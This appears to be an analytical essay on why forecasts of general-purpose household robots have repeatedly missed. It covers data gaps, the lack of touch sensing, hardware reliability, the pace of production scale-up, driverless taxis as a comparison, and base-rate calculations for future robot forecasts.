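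80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career-advice organisation, calls the stronger Metaculus definition too strict because robotics lags behind, so an AI that could do remote office work or help with research might still fail. It also calls the definition too loose, since a system could pass every test without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. The review gives the median forecast in February 2026 as 2033, more than two years earlier than the median eight months before. A reader can't tell from this change whether forecasters had become more hopeful about robots, software or both.

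Assembling a model car also resembles the LEGO task, which the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 seem to have expected too early. A forecaster who expects the model car task to be done by 2030 should have a reason to think this forecast will be more accurate.

On another Metaculus question, 112 forecasters gave a 74 percent chance that before 2030 a company will sell, for less than $20,000, a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video. This could come true without producing a useful servant, because a robot could learn to fold towels from a video and still drop every third one.

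### A hundred thousand years of reading

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known argument that robots will take much longer to develop than chatbots did. He explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs recordings that combine video with the commands sent to its motors. The largest reported set contained about one year of such data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, a set as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years to collect.

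This calculation assumes that data collection will never speed up, but it already had by April 2026, when Generalist reported half a million hours of recordings. That is about 57 years, and Generalist would need to double it almost 11 times to reach 100,000 years, or 876 million hours. This would take until late 2031 if the total doubled every six months, or until early 2037 if it doubled every year.

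People can also produce many hours of data if somebody pays for the equipment. About 440,000 workers wearing recording devices would produce 876 million hours in a working year of 2,000 hours. But most of Generalist's recordings show human hands and contain no robot commands, so Goldberg might not count them. Physical Intelligence's experiments showed that variety matters too, and 440,000 people packing the same box would add very little variety.

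How much data robots need is even less certain than how fast it can be collected. No experiment has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Most robot models start from a vision-language model, which already benefits from those 100,000 years of reading. By the age of five, a child has been awake for roughly 25,000 hours and can handle most things in a kitchen, though evolution had already shaped the child's brain and hands. The data gap is good evidence that robots have learned from much less than chatbots, but it is a poor basis for calculating when general-purpose robots will arrive.

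Goldberg considers two cheaper sources of data, simulation and YouTube. Simulators model contact too inaccurately, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding clothes, but software can't accurately recover the movement of each finger from a two-dimensional image. Figure's later test in 30 homes suggests that imprecise recordings of people still help a great deal with tidying and handling towels, though they may not be enough to teach a robot finer tasks such as threading a needle.

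Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and he plans to collect that data by putting limited robots to work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells machines that sort parcels. They combine learned software with conventional methods, such as calculating the joint angles for a chosen grip. In four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Goldberg has a commercial reason to favour this approach, but unlike a data-collection centre, it has customers who pay for the work that produces the recordings. However, what a robot learns from parcels may not help it much with dishes.

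The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg's view with those of Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who expect humanoids to do factory work, housework and surgery within a few years. Roboticists disagree about whether more data or more engineering is the better approach.

### Lighting a match with numb fingers

No amount of video records what hands feel. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long, although she can still see normally and has feeling in the rest of her hand.

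A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force. Most robot hands have no comparable sensors, and a camera can't record what they measure.

Brooks builds his argument on machine learning's great successes, which were in speech, images and text. In each case, he writes, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form they knew would keep what mattered. Telephone engineers had learned which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Cameras and image networks preserved which points lie next to each other, as the eye and brain do. Writing had already turned language into symbols that people could store and copy. Nobody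 has a comparable way to record a touch, transmit it and play it back, so engineers don't know what a touch recording should contain. He concludes that training on video alone can't produce real dexterity, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about missing data. Many recent image models work at least as well as the ones Brooks describes, with much less built-in structure. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match, and robots without a sense of touch have done more than his essay might lead a reader to expect, including folding boxes with a 99 percent success rate.

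But success at folding may be a poor guide to other chores. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, and the robot can see whether it has hold of the towel and doesn't have to press hard. Companies that choose their own tests will naturally choose tasks like this. Holson has proposed harder ones, such as hanging up a man's shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

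Better hands would bring back the old problem of wear. Engineers developed grippers with two flat jaws in the mid-1960s. According to Brooks, these are still the most common kind because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If each of the roughly 100 in total failed once in 100,000 hours, one would fail about every 1,000 hours, or every eight months in a robot that worked four hours a day.

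Many factory customers want robots to be 99.99 percent reliable because downtime is expensive. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonie Wise of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics says that a factory running at 99 percent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At 99.99 percent, the loss would be about three minutes a month. She says that Agility has reached this level in a few jobs, but not with a robot that does many.

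Brooks also expects the price of robots to fall much less than the price of computers did. Engineers made computers cheaper by making their parts smaller, but a robot that lifts a saucepan needs motors and a frame strong enough to lift it. In an interview that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks suggests that current machines might be four times as large as they need to be, which would allow a fourfold cut in price. He may be too pessimistic, since mass production and competition lower prices even when a machine stays the same size. The real price of an industrial robot fell about eightfold between 1981 and 2024, but computers improved by far more than that in any ten of those years.

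### Which causes have gone

People can accept all these difficulties and still reject the comparison with earlier robots. They can argue that the forecasts failed mainly because programmers had to supply each robot's knowledge by hand, and that this is no longer necessary. If they are right, the old forecasts are no better a guide to robots that learn than the failures of early flying machines were to aircraft with petrol engines. The table lists the main causes of the earlier misses and shows how far each still applies.

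| Cause of earlier misses | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programmers had to describe each object and task | Largely gone |
| Computers were too slow to interpret camera images | Gone for most chores |
| Robots failed in unfamiliar rooms | Much reduced, but failures are still common |
| Hands had little sense of touch | Mostly unchanged outside laboratories and a few new products |
| Complicated arms and hands broke down | Better, but no long test in homes |
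| The work cost more than a person's | Unchanged for housework |

The causes that no longer apply made a general-purpose robot impossible in principle for anyone who couldn't write down all the rules. The remaining causes are more ordinary engineering problems, and engineers have solved many of those in cars and washing machines. But a demonstration becomes a product only when engineers solve these problems, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that step.

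AI may help with the remaining problems too, but it is likely to speed up the software side of robotics more than the testing of hardware. It can write control software, set up simulations and search through thousands of designs for a finger joint, but it can't shorten every experiment. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot makes fewer than one mistake in 3,000 steps takes about 9,000 steps without a mistake. At ten seconds a step, one robot needs 25 hours, and 25 robots need one hour. Adding robots doesn't shorten a wear test in the same way. To find out whether a gearbox survives 5,000 hours of normal use, somebody has to run one nonstop for nearly seven months, or trust a harsher test that may wear it out differently.

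### Robots that build robots

A robot that could do nearly any physical job could also make more robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide what they call an industrial explosion into three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines that can reproduce themselves without people, then manufacturing that places individual atoms. They consider the case for runaway self-improvement stronger in physical industry than in software, and discuss whether the physical economy could eventually double in size every week.

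The comparison with software is worth taking seriously because robots that could mine, build and assemble could multiply without new discoveries. Software improves itself only if each discovery makes the next one easy enough to find, and discoveries often become harder. Doubling the number of robots and factories could roughly double the output of new ones, until materials or energy ran short. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and annual output would have to double 16 times to reach a billion. That would take 16 years if each doubling took a year, and 16 months if each took a month.

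Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay from January 2025, reaches a billion a year without robots that reproduce themselves. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, starts with the world's car industry, which makes about 90 million cars a year weighing 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make

90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year.

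Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years with a strong enough incentive. He also assumes that costs drop by 20 percent each time production doubles, so ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $10,000. If that robot worked around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost about 40 cents an hour.

A household robot would be used less. At two hours a day, the same hardware would cost about $4.60 an hour before repairs, so factories and mines would probably buy capable robots long before most families did. Weight is also a crude measure of a factory's output, since a press that stamps car doors can't make a thumb-sized gearbox. One commenter on the essay thought that going from hand-built laboratory machines to mass production would take 20 years. Another, commenting on *How quickly could robots scale up* at LessWrong, guessed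 that production would reach a billion humanoids a year about one year after superintelligent AI arrived. Neither gave a detailed calculation.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) did the calculation part by part for the research group Epoch AI. They first looked at cases where war suddenly created demand. American fighter plane production, which had been growing by 25 percent a year, grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. Synthetic rubber went from almost nothing to a large industry in four years, with huge government investment.

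Denain and Rivière then looked for the part or resource that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Each would take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually over two years in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the joint gears that are also in short supply for Optimus. World output of two common types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. Figures for these gears are uncertain. Denain and Rivière put output of harmonic reducers, a third type, at 12 million a year, about five times the number implied by the Chinese report on Tesla's plans.

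If robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027 and demand shot up, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output then grew from 10 million as fast as wartime fighter production, it would reach 78 million two years later, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so these figures may be too low if AI managers turn out to be much better than human ones.

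All of these calculations start from a robot that can already do the work unaided. They cover the time from then until widespread use, and give no reason to expect such a robot any sooner. Todd writes that current robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler. One can therefore agree with Brooks that dexterous humanoids are more than ten years away and with Todd that they would spread fast once they existed. The old forecasts failed at the earlier stage of building a capable robot, before the spread that Todd describes could begin.

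### AI with borrowed hands

A stronger reason to doubt that the robot record will delay AI's physical effects is that AI can direct people instead of robots. Billions of people already have the necessary dexterity, so this requires no new hardware. A biologist can carry out an experiment that a model designed, and a technician wearing a camera and an earpiece can follow instructions that a model gives in response to the video. This is the first phase of the industrial explosion that Davidson and MacAskill describe.

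How much it could achieve depends on how people spend their time. If AI removes a share *s* of the time a job takes and the rest stays the same, each worker's output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

A repairer who spends half the day working out what is wrong could do at most twice as many repairs if AI diagnosed every fault instantly. Tripling the output would mean cutting the time per repair by two thirds, and most of the remaining time would be travel and handwork. Instructions also can't replace practice. A beginner who is told which two pipes to weld still needs training to weld them neatly.

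In biology and data-centre construction, having people do the physical work under expert guidance could postpone the need for robots by years. Forecasts that AI will discover drugs or speed up science shouldn't be expected to slip by as much as robot forecasts have, although laboratories and trials will still limit progress. Housework is different because a household robot is meant to relieve people of the physical work, and a parent who folds laundry under expert guidance still has to do the folding.

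### The driverless taxi

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these arguments because they are robots that work in places nobody has arranged for them, and forecasters were confident about them too. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people could use the company's driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have large numbers of cars without steering wheels in taxi services by 2021. In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

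All of these dates passed without the promised cars. The company developing Ford's system closed in 2022. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each. But Google's project became Waymo, which opened its service around Phoenix to the public in 2020, about eight years after Brin predicted it would take five. Early in 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, which is still a tiny fraction of the trips Americans make by car.

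Goldberg describes Waymo's cars as combining learned software with conventional engineering, so their success doesn't show that learning alone was enough. People also help remotely when a car meets something unfamiliar. The car then records what happened, which helps improve the next version. Goldberg hopes other robots will be developed in the same way.

Cars had several advantages over household robots. Factories already made reliable cars by the million, so Waymo could add sensors and a computer instead of inventing a durable body. A car's controls are little more than steering, accelerating and braking, and sensors can record exactly how a person uses them. A car also has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works on. But a driverless car must be extremely safe from its first day with the public, whereas a company can start a light household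 robot on towels and keep it away from knives.

In 2007 several cars finished a DARPA race through mock city streets, and 13 years later the public could take a driverless taxi. If Figure's 2026 test in 30 homes is at about the same stage as that race, the same interval would put a dependable household service in 2039. The stages may not match, because the cars drove on a closed course and the robots worked in real homes. The comparison is mainly useful as a caution against extreme forecasts, since driverless taxis did arrive after many missed dates but were not everywhere within a year or two of opening in one city.

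### Separate dates for software and robots

Forecasters can take both lessons into account by dividing a broad forecast into parts. The chance that AI can do all human work by a certain year is

P(software) × P(robots | software),

where the first term is the chance that AI can do all the non-physical work by then, and the second is the chance that robots can do the physical work by then if the software has arrived. Someone who puts these at 60 and 40 percent for 2040 should give 24 percent to the whole forecast. Someone who agrees about software but thinks it would speed up robotics enormously might use 80 percent for the second term and get 48 percent. The calculation is simple, but it shows that these two people disagree only about robots.

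Recent errors are a good reason to keep forecasts about software separate from forecasts about physical tasks. In the 2022 survey, AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, and 80,000 Hours judges that it could do so by 2023 or 2024. The 2016 respondents' date for the Putnam competition was 25 years too late, while their date for laundry was several years too early. Moving every AI date later because of the robot record would have made the software forecasts worse. This difference is recent and may not last. Thinking machines fell behind RAND's forecasts by about as much as robots did.

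Some forecasters already limit their claims to cognitive work. FutureSearch tracks how researchers' predicted dates for AGI have changed, using a definition that covers most "purely cognitive labor" and no physical work. To plan for a world without manual jobs, a reader of such a forecast still has to add their own estimate for robots.

### Ten failures or four

The robot part needs a starting estimate, and it is hard to get one from a record with no successes. Dividing 0 hits by 10 forecasts gives a chance of zero, which is far too confident after only ten cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for this situation. Suppose that every forecast has the same unknown chance *p* of coming true on time, and that at the start all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After *n* misses and no hits, the average value of *p* is

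∫ *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

with both integrals taken from 0 to 1. Ten missed forecasts of a general-purpose robot would therefore give the next one a chance of 1 in 12, or about 8 percent.

But the ten forecasts are not independent. Engelberger's forecasts for 1985, 1990 and 1991 were all too hopeful about the same technology. The rule gives 1 in 6 if the ten amount to four waves of optimism, in the 1960s, the 1980s, the 2000s and the years since 2016, and 1 in 3 if they all repeated a single mistake.

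New evidence multiplies the odds that the next forecast is right. A chance of 1 in 6 is odds of 1 to 5. If the recent results from robots trained with machine learning are three times as likely to appear when the forecast is right as when it is wrong, the odds become 3 to 5, a chance of about 38 percent.

| Independent failures | No new evidence | Evidence 3 times likelier under success | Evidence 10 times likelier under success |
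|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 21% | 48% |
| 4 | 17% | 38% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 83% |

These percentages are illustrations, and the rule gives the same answer for a forecast due in 2030 as for one due in 2060. Counting years instead of forecasts avoids this defect. If each of the 62 years since the RAND study is a trial in which no general-purpose household robot came into widespread use, the chance that one will within the next *m* years is *m* / (63 + *m*). That is about 14 percent for ten years and 32 percent for thirty, before any new evidence.

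The table also shows the two main points of disagreement, which are how many separate failures there were and how much the recent results should count. Few people dispute that the old forecasts failed, but the number of separate failures depends on whether hand-written programs caused most of them. A sceptic can point out that earlier periods also had impressive machines, such as Freddy and the towel-folding PR2, and that no household product followed. If such demonstrations appear in every wave, successful or not, the recent ones are only weak evidence of success, and the estimate should stay near the left of the table.

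An optimist can answer that no robot in those waves could have entered 30 unfamiliar homes and finished more than half of its chores. That is a good reason to use a ratio above one, but a ratio of ten seems hard to justify while companies choose the tasks and score the results themselves. Several months of unaided work in a few hundred ordinary homes, with outsiders counting every failure and repair, would justify a much higher ratio.
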